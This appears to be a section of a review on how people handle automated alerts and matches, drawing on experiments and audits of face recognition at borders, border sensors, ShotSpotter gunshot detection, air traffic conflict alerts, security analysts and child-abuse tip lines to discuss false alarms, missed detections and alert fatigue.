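Impostors are much rarer at a border than in any of these experiments. According to Carragher and Hancock, the European border agency Frontex requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and to reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. Suppose that gates perform exactly at these limits and that one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor. Out of 10 million travellers, the gates would reject 999 of the 1,000 impostors, along with about 500,000 genuine travellers. They would accept the remaining impostor among 9.5 million others. (An impostor who has borrowed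 the passport of someone who looks similar would probably get through more often.)

An officer who handles rejected travellers would therefore meet about 500 genuine ones for every impostor. Howard and colleagues warn that officers may get into the habit of explaining away these "no match" results and overruling them, which would be a cry-wolf effect.

The algorithm can still be useful here. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller et al., 2024) reports that face recognition helps people detect rare mismatches. In the example, a rejection raises the chance that a traveller is an impostor from one in 10,000 to one in 500, which is a good reason to look more closely. When the algorithm accepts an impostor, it offers no such help. The officer sees the word "match" after a long run of genuine travellers, and both encourage the officer to let the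 impostor pass. The third group of Kent students was in a similar position and caught few of the impostors.

### Choosing from candidate lists

In a database search, the reviewer must decide whether any of several similar faces is the right one. White and colleagues (2015) tested students alongside passport officers who used face recognition in their daily work. Software searched a database of passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to a given face. According to Carragher and Hancock's summary, participants found the right person in only 45% of the lists that included that person, and correctly rejected only 45% of the lists that did not. The officers did no better than the students, and both groups made errors on more than half of the lists. Error rates were above 60% for photographs of children.

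Suppose 100 lists include the right person and 100 do not. At these rates, reviewers would name the right person 45 times and a wrong person at least 55 times, so more than half of the names they passed on would be wrong. The actual share depends on how often the person is in the database, which investigators usually do not know.

White and colleagues also tested a group of highly trained facial examiners, who scored about 20 percentage points higher than the students and passport officers. Using the software every day was not enough to improve the officers' performance. The examiners' advantage could come from their training, from working with experienced colleagues or from how agencies select them. The study compared existing groups, so it cannot separate these explanations.

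In a 2018 experiment by Heyer and colleagues, cited by Carragher and Hancock, both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the number of candidates increased. An agency that lengthens its candidate lists to reduce the algorithm's misses may therefore lose some of the benefit to additional mistakes by reviewers. In GAO's figures for the FBI, lengthening the list from one candidate to 50 prevented a miss in only 0.6% of searches, which is small compared with reviewers' error rates.

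### The order of the list

Dror and colleagues (2012) tested whether the ranking of candidates influences fingerprint examiners by shuffling the lists they were given. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that those examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one.

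In this case the computer's output did change where people looked. A reviewer with a single pair of faces has nothing else to examine, but a reviewer with a list has to divide their time among the candidates. Someone who spends longest on the first print may only glance at the correct one further down. Lists can therefore both shift a reviewer's criterion for declaring a match and draw attention away from the correct candidate.

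Favouring the top candidate can be reasonable in real searches, because a good algorithm usually ranks the right person first when that person is in the database. Dror and colleagues made the order uninformative without telling the examiners, who may have been following a habit that serves them well in ordinary work. The habit is harmful when the right person is not in the database, because an innocent person is then ranked first.

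### Confidence scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka, of Towson University, tested the effect of other details shown beside the candidates. They analysed answers from 149 paid online participants in the US acting as facial examiners. Each participant compared a security camera image of a robber with three candidates, rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, and then chose one as the robber or answered "none of them". All the candidates were presumably innocent people whose photographs the researchers had found online, so "none of them" was always the right answer.

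In one task, each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, the volunteers read that one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had served in the military and one had been in prison at the time of the robbery. The researchers assigned all these details at random.

| Detail beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of those who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
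| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |

The confidence scores changed the similarity ratings. Volunteers rated the face with a score of 98 about one point higher than the face with a score of 84. But the scores had no detectable effect on whom the volunteers identified as the robber. The 110 who chose a candidate split almost evenly among the three. With so few people, the true share for the top candidate could be from about 26% to 43%, so a moderate effect is still possible.

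A criminal record had nearly the opposite effects. It raised the similarity ratings only slightly, and the overall test for differences among the three ratings fell just short of statistical significance. But volunteers chose the candidate with a record about twice as often as either of the others. Some chose the man who had been in prison at the time, perhaps because they noticed the word "prison" and overlooked the date.

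The experiment cannot show that a criminal record is generally more misleading than a score. The candidates were white men in the task with scores and Black men in the task with biographies, and most of the volunteers were white. Stewart and Kukucka point out that people find it harder to identify faces of another race, which could have made the volunteers more open to suggestion. The candidate with a score of 98 also always came first, so position could partly explain the higher ratings. Many volunteers were also not paying close attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true.

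The large number of false identifications may be the more worrying result. Although most of the candidates did not look much like the robber, 74% of the volunteers identified someone in the task with scores, and 57% did in the task with biographies. A real search of millions of faces would return strangers who look more like the suspect.

### Volunteers and serving officers

Apart from the tests by White, Heyer and Dror and their colleagues, the results so far come mostly from students and paid volunteers. This is true of all the evidence from Kent and Maryland, Carragher and Hancock's five experiments, the later study of trust, and the Towson experiment. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers earned £2.50 a session, which gave them little reason to take great care over a difficult pair. An officer has more reason to be careful, but also has to deal with queues and other duties, and may have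 seen the software get it right for years.

Passport officers score about average on face-matching tests, which suggests that experience alone does not improve performance. Trained examiners do better, and Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which they were also more reluctant than novices to declare a match. This reluctance should protect innocent people, but it should also lead examiners to miss more true matches.

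However, skill may not protect against suggestion. In a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In a 2019 study by van den Eeden and colleagues, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Neither experiment involved face recognition, but both give reason to doubt that professionals would resist a wrong label.

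### Combining independent judgments

A person and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone if neither sees the other's answer. In this method, called fusion, each rates how likely it is that two photographs show the same person, and a computer calculates a weighted average of the ratings. In a 2018 study led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips and colleagues found that fusing a forensic examiner's judgment with an algorithm's was the most accurate arrangement. In an earlier experiment, which Fysh and Bindemann cite, combining ratings from ordinary observers and algorithms gave nearly perfect results.

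This is consistent with the finding that people make an algorithm's results worse when they review its answers. Suppose an examiner thinks two faces are probably different and would rate them −1 on Howard's scale, while the algorithm's result is equivalent to a 3. The equally weighted average is 1, or "somewhat certain" that they are the same person. If the examiner sees the algorithm's answer first and moves to 0, the average becomes 1.5. The algorithm has influenced the result twice, and the examiner's doubt counts for less than it should.

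With fusion, the reviewer also no longer decides how much weight to give the algorithm. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers gave an accurate algorithm far too little weight, but a formula can set the weight from the past results of both the person and the algorithm. It can also factor in how confident each judgment is, so that a person who is confident can outweigh a low-confidence result from the algorithm.

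The formula for optimal weighting gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy could improve by combining people's judgments with the algorithm's. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers had a *d'* of about 1.7 alone, and the 92.9% algorithm had a *d'* of 2.93. If their errors were independent, the best weighted average would have a *d'* of about 3.4 and be right about 95% of the time. The volunteers who saw the algorithm's answer were right 84% of the time. The real gain would be smaller than the formula suggests, because people and algorithms tend to struggle with the same faces. There would be no gain on a test that the algorithm already answers perfectly, as the real algorithm did in this experiment.

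None of these experiments compared the two arrangements directly by having the same examiners work both ways, and Carragher and Hancock call for research on whether fusion would help in practice. Fusion takes time because a person must judge every pair without help. The NIST examiners could study the photographs at length, while an officer at a border has seconds. Carragher and Hancock add that reviewers would still need a way to report absurd errors, such as a match between two people who are obviously different.

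Fusion is also harder to apply to a database search. The examiner can judge each candidate without seeing its score or rank, as some fingerprint examiners already recommend. But the judgment is not fully independent, because the algorithm chose the candidates for their resemblance to the person in the image. Evidence of where a candidate was at the time of the crime is a better check.

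## Audits and operating records of deployed systems

Records from deployed systems are harder to interpret than experiments, because usually nobody knows whether an alert was correct until an officer checks it. If a patrol officer responds to a gunshot alert, glances down the street and drives off, the alert is recorded as unconfirmed, whether the sound came from a firework or a pistol. The share of alerts that officers confirm therefore depends on how thoroughly they looked as well as how good the detector is.

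### Ground sensors on the US border

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005) covers every alert from the US Border Patrol's buried sensors in six sectors of the border over five days. Each alert opened a ticket in a computer system. A dispatcher radioed the alert to an agent, who was supposed to investigate and report the cause.

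| Outcome | Southwest border (29,710 alerts) | Northern border (2,077 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 252 (0.8%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Crossers seen but not arrested | 3% | Under 1% |
| False alarm with a known cause | 34% | 92% |
| Cause never established | 62% | 7% |

On the southwest border, about 8% of the sensor alerts with a known cause came from people crossing illegally. Most of the others came from local traffic, trains or animals. The sensors' positive predictive value (PPV), the share of all alerts that were real, was about 8% if the unexplained alerts were like the explained ones, about 3% if they were all false, and about 66% if they were all real.

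According to the inspectors, 62% of alerts went unexplained because sometimes the dispatcher could not pass on the alert in time, no agent was free, or the agent arrived too late. They did not cite a cry-wolf effect, in which agents stop responding after too many false alarms. The average southwest sector received an alert every 44 seconds, compared with one every ten minutes in the north. At one site, a single dispatcher handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras. Between September 2001 and March 2005, the number of Border Patrol agents rose by 1,255, while the number of dispatchers fell by three.

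Workload is a more likely explanation than low positive predictive value (PPV) for why agents ignored alerts. If a low PPV were enough, agents in the northern sectors should have ignored the most, because fewer than two in 100 alerts there were known to be real. Yet staff there established the cause of 93% of alerts. A heavy workload also led students in a study by Manzey and colleagues to ignore alarms.

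This comparison is limited because the sectors differed in more than workload, and an agent who doubted an alert could have said he was busy. Staff also recorded outcomes inconsistently. One southwest sector labelled 10,252 alerts "Unidentified", meaning that an agent may have investigated but reported no result. Another labelled 7,503 "Not Available", meaning that an agent had investigated but had no result yet. Agents may therefore have investigated many of the alerts that look ignored.

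Camera observations led to arrests far more often than sensor alerts did, in 57% of 155 cases on the southwest border. The inspectors warned that this comparison is misleading, because the cameras could not detect anything by themselves and dispatchers opened a ticket only after seeing something suspicious on the screen. Still, it suggests that checking a camera first could save many wasted drives. In 2005 dispatchers could rarely do this, because the two borders had only 255 working camera sites and the cameras did not turn automatically towards a triggered sensor.

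None of the sector officials the inspectors interviewed said they were analysing how accurate the alerts were. More than a decade later, GAO found that poor data still limited what the Border Patrol could say about the benefits of its surveillance technology.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection system that uses human reviewers. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that Chicago police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers reported a probable gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

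The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that police responded to 940 gunshot alerts in June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), found that 47 had another cause, such as firecrackers (5%), and could not determine the cause of the other 771 (82%). In the other months that the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

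An unconfirmed alert may still be correct. Someone may fire into the air and leave before the police arrive, and casings are hard to find in the dark. New York police also objected that later investigation may confirm a shooting, although they do not track how often this happens. For June 2023, counting only confirmed alerts as correct gives a PPV of 13%, while counting every alert that officers did not disprove gives 95%. This difference in counting may help explain how the company could claim 97% accuracy, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021), while Chicago's analysts found evidence of a gun crime after only about one alert in ten.

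These figures show little about how far officers trust the system, because officers were following a rule when they responded. Police orders in Chicago required an immediate dispatch, with the same priority as a gun crime in progress, and New York sent officers to all 940 alerts. A sceptical officer would still go to the scene but would search it less carefully.

If officers searched less carefully as unconfirmed alerts piled up, the share of confirmed alerts should have fallen. It fell slightly in Chicago's monthly counts. Officers reported gun crimes after 9.8% of alerts in the first five months of 2020 and 8.2% in the same months of 2021, while the number of alerts rose by 59%. But more fireworks, or more shots that left no evidence, would also have lowered the share. Auditors would need a record of how officers searched, such as body-camera footage, to distinguish between these explanations.

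New York's records provide some evidence that officers still took the alerts seriously. They spent an average of 32 minutes at the scene before closing an unconfirmed alert, and 20 minutes when they found a harmless cause. Officers who had stopped trusting the system would probably have left sooner. However, the auditors measured the time from the first officers' arrival until the police closed the initial investigation, and officers may have spent some of it on things other than searching.

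### Stops in areas with many alerts

False alarms may also make officers more suspicious of people, a different problem from the cry-wolf effect. Chicago's analysts matched 1,056 of the alerts (2.1%) to street stops of 1,740 people. Officers patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152.

Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but gave no alert number. The analysts read 72 of these, and in ten the officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for their actions during it. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. In another, officers thought a heavy object in a man's pocket might be a gun, partly because of the many alerts nearby. They patted him down and found no weapon. If the sample is typical, officers used this reasoning in about 190 of the 1,366 reports. The estimate is rough because the analysts chose one report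 from each police district per quarter, regardless of how many the district had filed.

An officer who suspects someone because of the number of gunshot alerts in the neighbourhood needs to know how many of those alerts were real. Hardly anyone knows, because most alerts are never confirmed, so a neighbourhood with many fireworks can look like one with many guns. Even if every alert were genuine, the total would be weak evidence about any one person there.

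In Chicago and Kansas City, ShotSpotter alerts led to no more enforcement than 911 calls did, according to a research summary from the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because a comparison of responses to alerts and calls leaves out stops that officers make on ordinary patrol. ShotSpotter can also increase the number of responses, which would produce more stops even if each alert is no more likely than a call to lead to one. In a St. Louis study that the Chicago Office of Inspector General cites, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the city installed sensors.

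Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the city settled a class action in August 2025 and agreed that an alert alone does not justify a stop or a pat-down. The officers in the ten reports had combined the area's history with something else, such as the object in the man's pocket, rather than relying on a single alert.

### Slower responses to other calls

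In New York, officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they did not confirm, or 14 hours a day. The total would double if two officers responded to each alert. The police replied that officers already on patrol handle the alerts, so the city pays no overtime for them. Those officers still cannot answer other calls while they investigate an alert.

Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, estimated how ShotSpotter affected responses to 911 calls in Chicago. They compared response times as police districts adopted the system at different times. After a district adopted it, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to 911 calls, and officers arrived 13% later and were less likely to make an arrest. Vogel (2024), in *Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?*, gives the delays as one minute to dispatch and nearly two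 minutes to arrival. He describes them as delays in answering ShotSpotter alerts, but the study measured responses to 911 calls. The *Journal of Human Resources* published the study online in July 2026.

This harm would occur even if officers judged every alert correctly, because responding to any alert, true or false, takes time. A more accurate detector would reduce the delays only if it sent fewer alerts.

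If ShotSpotter caused the delays, removing it should have shortened them. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* claims that response times improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that used to have sensors. SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis has no peer review or written method and ignores seasonal changes. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objections are reasonable. The 4.2-minute improvement is also more than twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to the system, so something else probably changed as well.

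ShotSpotter seems to bring police to gunfire sooner. In New York, officers reached the scene 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. New York police argue that the gain is larger, because people often hesitate before they call. A city must weigh faster help at some shootings against slower help for other callers. Smart Cities Dive reports the company's complaint that the New York audit considered only whether officers confirmed a shooting, a measure that leaves out the benefit of a faster response.

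### Why misses rarely appear in the records

When a detector misses something, it creates no ticket, so nobody is sent to investigate. Border Patrol officials told the inspectors that they would need to know how many people tried to cross and how many succeeded to measure the benefit of their sensors. They had neither number. The statistics include alerts that agents never explained but omit people who walked past the sensors without triggering them.

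New York is an exception, because its contract requires ShotSpotter to meet a target for missed shootings. If officers or 911 callers report a shooting for which there was no alert, the police notify the company. The contract then measures performance as:

alerts / (alerts + undetected shootings + dismissed shootings)

A shooting is undetected if the sensors missed it, and dismissed if they picked it up but the software or a reviewer classified it as something else. The target is 90%, and the company owes the city a credit if it falls short too often.

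The numerator of this formula includes false alerts, so a firework that the company reports as gunfire improves its score. In Manhattan in 2022, the system sent 1,518 alerts, failed to detect 156 shootings and dismissed 57, which gives a score of 88%. If officers confirmed 8% to 20% of those alerts, the range that auditors found across the city in the months they sampled, the system would have detected 121 to 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213. Its hit rate for confirmed shootings would then be 36% to 59%. The system performed worse in Manhattan than in the other four boroughs, partly because of noise and dense buildings, and Manhattan's share of confirmed alerts may have differed from the city's.

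The 57 dismissed shootings are a rare record of errors made after detection. They make up about a quarter of the known misses in Manhattan, and better microphones would not have prevented them. But the figures do not separate the reviewers' mistakes from the software's.

The contract also gives the company a reason to report doubtful sounds, because a miss counts against it and a false alarm does not. In the first half of 2023, the system met its target in every borough, but officers confirmed only 8 to 13% of alerts, down from 20% in July 2022 and 17% in September 2022. A lower alert threshold could explain the drop, but the auditors do not report one. The company had also moved and replaced sensors, and the months sampled in 2022 came from a different season, so either may have contributed.

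Even New York's count of misses is incomplete, since it depends on someone noticing the gunfire and reporting it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites research from Washington, DC, in which residents called 911 about only 12.4% of shooting incidents. That research used ShotSpotter's own data, so false alarms may have made the share look too low. In the St. Louis study, 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed sensors, perhaps because residents assumed the system would alert the police. When calls drop, the city also learns of fewer misses.

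### Covert tests at airports

Covert testers know what they are carrying, so they can count misses directly. According to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*, TSA failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal Homeland Security test in 2015. Screeners at the European airport that Buser studied did far better in covert tests, but those tests may have been much easier.

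The 95% figure covers the human-machine system as a whole, so readers cannot tell from it whether a machine failed to raise an alarm, an officer dismissed a correct alarm, or an officer overlooked an item that no machine had flagged. Each failure would need a different remedy. Publishing a breakdown by type of failure could help attackers, which may be one reason only the total is public.

The failures in 2015 may have occurred partly because people who have found one item tend to overlook a second. Stephen Mitroff, a cognitive scientist at George Washington University, studied this tendency using data from *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game in which players search simulated bags. According to Live Science, players overlooked a second item 6% of the time when it was identical to the first and nearly 20% of the time when it was different. This resembles the effect of miscues on Huegli and colleagues'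 screeners, but results from a phone game are weak evidence about trained officers.

### Real alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control provides a better test of the cry-wolf effect at work, because researchers can use radar records of where each aircraft went to check whether a warning was right. Software warns controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) checked 495 of these alerts from US control centres and found that 45% were false. The rate at individual centres ranged from 28% to 58%.

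Air traffic control centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at those centres ignored true alerts more often or answered them later. In a conference version of the study, which covers five centres, they also report that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

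This seems to contradict the laboratory results, but the controllers' alerts were much more reliable than those of most systems in this section:

| System | Alerts | Confirmed or true | Shown to be false | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest border sensors | 29,710 | About 3% | 34% | 62% |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | 50,176 | 9% | Not recorded separately | Up to 91% |
| ShotSpotter, New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% | 5% | 82% |
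| Air traffic conflict alerts | 495 | 55% | 45% | None |

In the experiments, too, people followed most true alarms once the PPV reached 60 to 70%. Controllers also watch the aircraft continuously and can judge most conflicts for themselves, whereas a patrol officer sent to a gunshot alert arrives minutes later, when there may be nothing left to see. The study therefore shows that professionals can tolerate many false alarms when they have good independent evidence, but not that they could do so with a PPV of 8% and little other evidence.

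When a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers in the study complied less with the system's alerts and relied more on the absence of an alert, much as Huegli's screeners dismissed more true alarms on bare explosives than on complete bombs.

Other counts of air traffic alerts are less favourable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisances, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they may have counted some true alerts as nuisances because controllers ignored them.

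In West Africa, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of operation and judged all but two false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*. A cry-wolf effect is much more likely there than at the US centres, but two true alerts are far too few to show whether controllers had stopped responding to them. The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers about how the false alarms had affected them.

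## Interviews and surveys on alert fatigue

Unlike the cry-wolf effect, alert fatigue can occur even when every alert is correct. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024) describes a local US police officer who handled 240 tips a year about online child sexual abuse, considered all of them worth following up, and still felt overwhelmed.

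### Analysts who guard computer networks

Large organizations employ analysts in security operations centres to watch their computer networks for intruders. Software raises an alert when activity matches a rule, other software combines related alerts into an alarm, and an analyst decides whether the alarm is real. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who do this work and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly for about an hour each.

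In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Some worked in organizations that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts had to read 100,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift, each would have less than six seconds per alert. Estimates of the positive predictive value (PPV) varied widely. One said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

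The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. When asked what they meant by a false positive, some analysts distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", in which the rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate or the organization has chosen to accept it. For example, a rule may correctly flag outdated versions of Java at a company that knows it has them. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers. The interviews are good evidence that analysts make this distinction, but weaker evidence about the proportion of benign triggers, because nobody counted the alarms.

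Shampoo that meets TSA's criteria for explosives is a benign trigger too, since the scanner has applied the criteria correctly. Rewriting a faulty rule can prevent false alarms, but recognizing a benign trigger often takes local knowledge. One team had been misled by a network that went quiet on Fridays because the customer had a different working week.

The distinction may also explain a disagreement between studies. Alahmadi and colleagues report that *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. People who count benign triggers as correct alarms will report fewer false positives. Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and analysts disagreed about what was wrong at their centres, so findings about false positives may depend on which group researchers ask.

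Some analysts distrusted alarms for reasons other than the error rate. One said he could not respect a tool that gave a one-sentence description and did not show why it had raised the alarm. Analysts thought more highly of rules they had written themselves. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, a general warning about why an aid might fail did not help students, but these analysts wanted the reason for each alarm.

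The 2013 attack on the retailer Target shows how hard it is to tell why an alert was ignored. Software detected the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have doubted the alarm. But the staff would also have taken no action if they had believed it and been too busy to investigate.

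### Police who receive child abuse tips

US law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline, tries to locate the suspect, and forwards the report to police. Many US reports go to one of 61 regional task forces. In 2023 these task forces received 908,762 reports, an average of about 14,900 each, and NCMEC considered 74% of the reports actionable.

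Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including platform and NCMEC staff and eight current or former US police officers. They found that one task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, roughly one per working hour. In that hour the detective would have to read the report, decide whether it describes a crime and establish which police force has jurisdiction. Establishing jurisdiction alone can require several subpoenas.

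Officers disagreed about how many reports were useless. One local officer called 90% of those he received "garbage", even though a task force had already selected them. Another, in a well-resourced department, said very few were truly unactionable. A true positive can still be unactionable, as when a platform correctly identifies an illegal image but supplies only a ten-year-old internet address for the uploader. Other reports concern illegal images that people shared as jokes or in outrage. One officer said some reported images obviously show adults.

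The researchers concluded that the volume of reports was only part of the problem. Two reports that each describe one uploaded image can look almost identical, yet one leads nowhere and the other leads to a child who is being abused. One investigation that began with a single image led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Looking at the file could help officers prioritize, but they often believe they need a warrant if nobody at the platform has viewed it. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study kept checking unreliable alarms, but each check took only seconds.

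### Automated reports in 2025 and 2026

Investigators have recently described receiving too many tips and too many bad ones. North Dakota's Bureau of Criminal Investigation received about 2,700 tips in 2025, a record, according to Route Fifty's *AI driving rise in child sexual abuse material cases* (2026). In North Carolina, tips rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2026 and exceeded 52,000 last year, according to Urgente24's *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online*, a Spanish-language summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Kevin Roughton, who commands the state's task force, said that automated systems report teenagers who trade crude insults in video games as if they were soliciting sex from a child. His team now spends much of its time on cases that any human reviewer would immediately recognize as harmless.

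Generated images also make each tip take longer. Bobbi Jo Pazdernik, who leads such investigations in Minnesota, described several investigators peering at a screen to decide whether the child in an image was real. She said her team's resources had not changed in ten years.

The largest known batch of false positives came from Amazon, which scanned billions of pieces of public web content before using them to train AI models. In 2025 it reported 1,098,047 items to NCMEC. Its staff later reviewed them and confirmed only 4,376, a PPV of 0.4%. Amazon told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that it scans for known abuse material. So many wrong matches are surprising, because Grossman and colleagues describe the usual matching software as highly accurate. A very loose match setting might explain them.

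According to NCMEC, Amazon's reports contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's reply that it did not have this information because of how it collects the data. Amazon has since said that it improved its detection in 2026 and will include actionable information where it can.

Amazon's false positives account for most of the national rise in AI-related reports, from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025, though Urgente24 presents the rise as growth in abuse. Few of these false positives can have reached a local detective, because nothing in them pointed to a suspect. A report about a teenager's insult that includes a name and location probably takes up more police time than a report with no details.

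The total number of reports is also a poor measure of police workload. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC, while North Carolina and North Dakota were receiving more reports. Part of the drop may have occurred because platforms missed more abuse. América TeVé's *Medidas de compañías tecnológicas dificultan lucha contra extorsión sexual de adolescentes* cites NCMEC's view that encrypted messaging, which makes abuse harder for platforms to detect, contributed to a 19% drop in 2024.

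Some platforms' reports have become less useful. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 35% of tips from the social network Grindr included a location in 2024, but only 4% did in 2025. Other platforms are extending detection to less certain cases. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes a language model that looks for advertisements that seem harmless but may lead to illegal material. This could catch offenders that image matching misses, but police may need more time to check a suspicion about an advertisement than a match to a known image.

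### Coping methods and the misses they create

People who can't examine every alert properly often start with the sources they trust. Network analysts look first at alerts from tools they consider reliable. Detectives prioritize tips that name a registered sex offender or someone in a position of trust, such as a teacher. This is sensible, but it gives lower priority to offenders who are unknown to police or who use false names. One person told Grossman and colleagues that unknown suspects should perhaps come before known offenders, because police have no idea how dangerous they are.

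Other teams investigate only the tips they rank highest. A Portland detective said his team investigates "probably 20%" of its tips because it lacks staff, according to Hoodline's *AI-Powered Predators Swamp Portland Cops With Child-Exploitation Tips* (2026). Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 tips would lead to an abuser and a team can investigate 200. If it chose at random, it would find 10 abusers and miss 40. If its ranking doubled the share of abusers among the tips it investigates, it would find 20 and miss 30. If software instead removed 400 tips that would not lead to an abuser, choosing 200 of the remaining 600 at random would find about 17. The team would still miss most of the abusers in both cases.

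Tips also lose value the longer they go unreviewed. At the time of the Stanford interviews, platforms had to keep the reported material for only 90 days. A former officer recalled that by the time detectives reached a lower-priority tip, the platform had often discarded crucial account information.

Handling alerts in bulk is another way to save time. When one meme spread across several platforms, NCMEC received a million reports in a day. It made changes so that staff could group the images, but clearing the backlog still took weeks, according to The Independent's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline*. NCMEC labels reports as "informational" when it knows that they contain memes or viral images, and US police generally take the label to mean that they can ignore the reports. But people may share the same image for different reasons, so someone who collects abuse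 images could go unnoticed among thousands who shared the meme in outrage.

Network analysts can also write suppression rules, which stop the software from raising certain alarms. One analyst had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the company's database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analyst said he could not turn off the detection rule, even though it was a poor one, because that would also have hidden real attacks of that kind. Even a narrower exception would leave a gap that an attacker could use.

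People may also pass doubtful alerts to someone else. Analysts who work for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that fear of missing something leads them to report too much. An employee of a platform that had recently begun sending tips to NCMEC told the Stanford researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think." In both cases, as under the gunshot detection contract in New York, the sender faces a greater penalty for a miss than for a false alarm. Over-reporting makes the sender feel safer, but the next person receives more alerts and a smaller share of them are correct.

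### The limits of self-report

People can describe their workload much better than their own misses. In the survey of network analysts, respondents largely agreed about false positives but were divided about false negatives. Five agreed that their tools frequently missed security events, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts, like screeners, may never learn that something was missed.

The same problem affects stories about minor tips that became major cases. One officer said that many big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. Such cases show that the ratings can be wrong, but they come only from tips that someone investigated, so we cannot use them to estimate how many similar cases remain among unopened tips. Grossman and colleagues cite estimates that 5 to 7.6% of the reports sent to US task forces lead to an arrest, and note that nobody knows how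 many would reveal abuse if police investigated them fully.

People may also misunderstand why they made a decision. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but the result suggests that researchers should watch people handle alerts as well as ask them how they do it.

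Officers may also misread the alerts. One saw password changes listed in a platform's reports and inferred that the platform was hinting at hacked accounts. He was right that one account had been hacked, but another interviewee told Grossman and colleagues at Stanford that the platform listed password changes in all its reports. The team often took one group's complaints to the other, which makes their findings more reliable than interviews with police alone would be.

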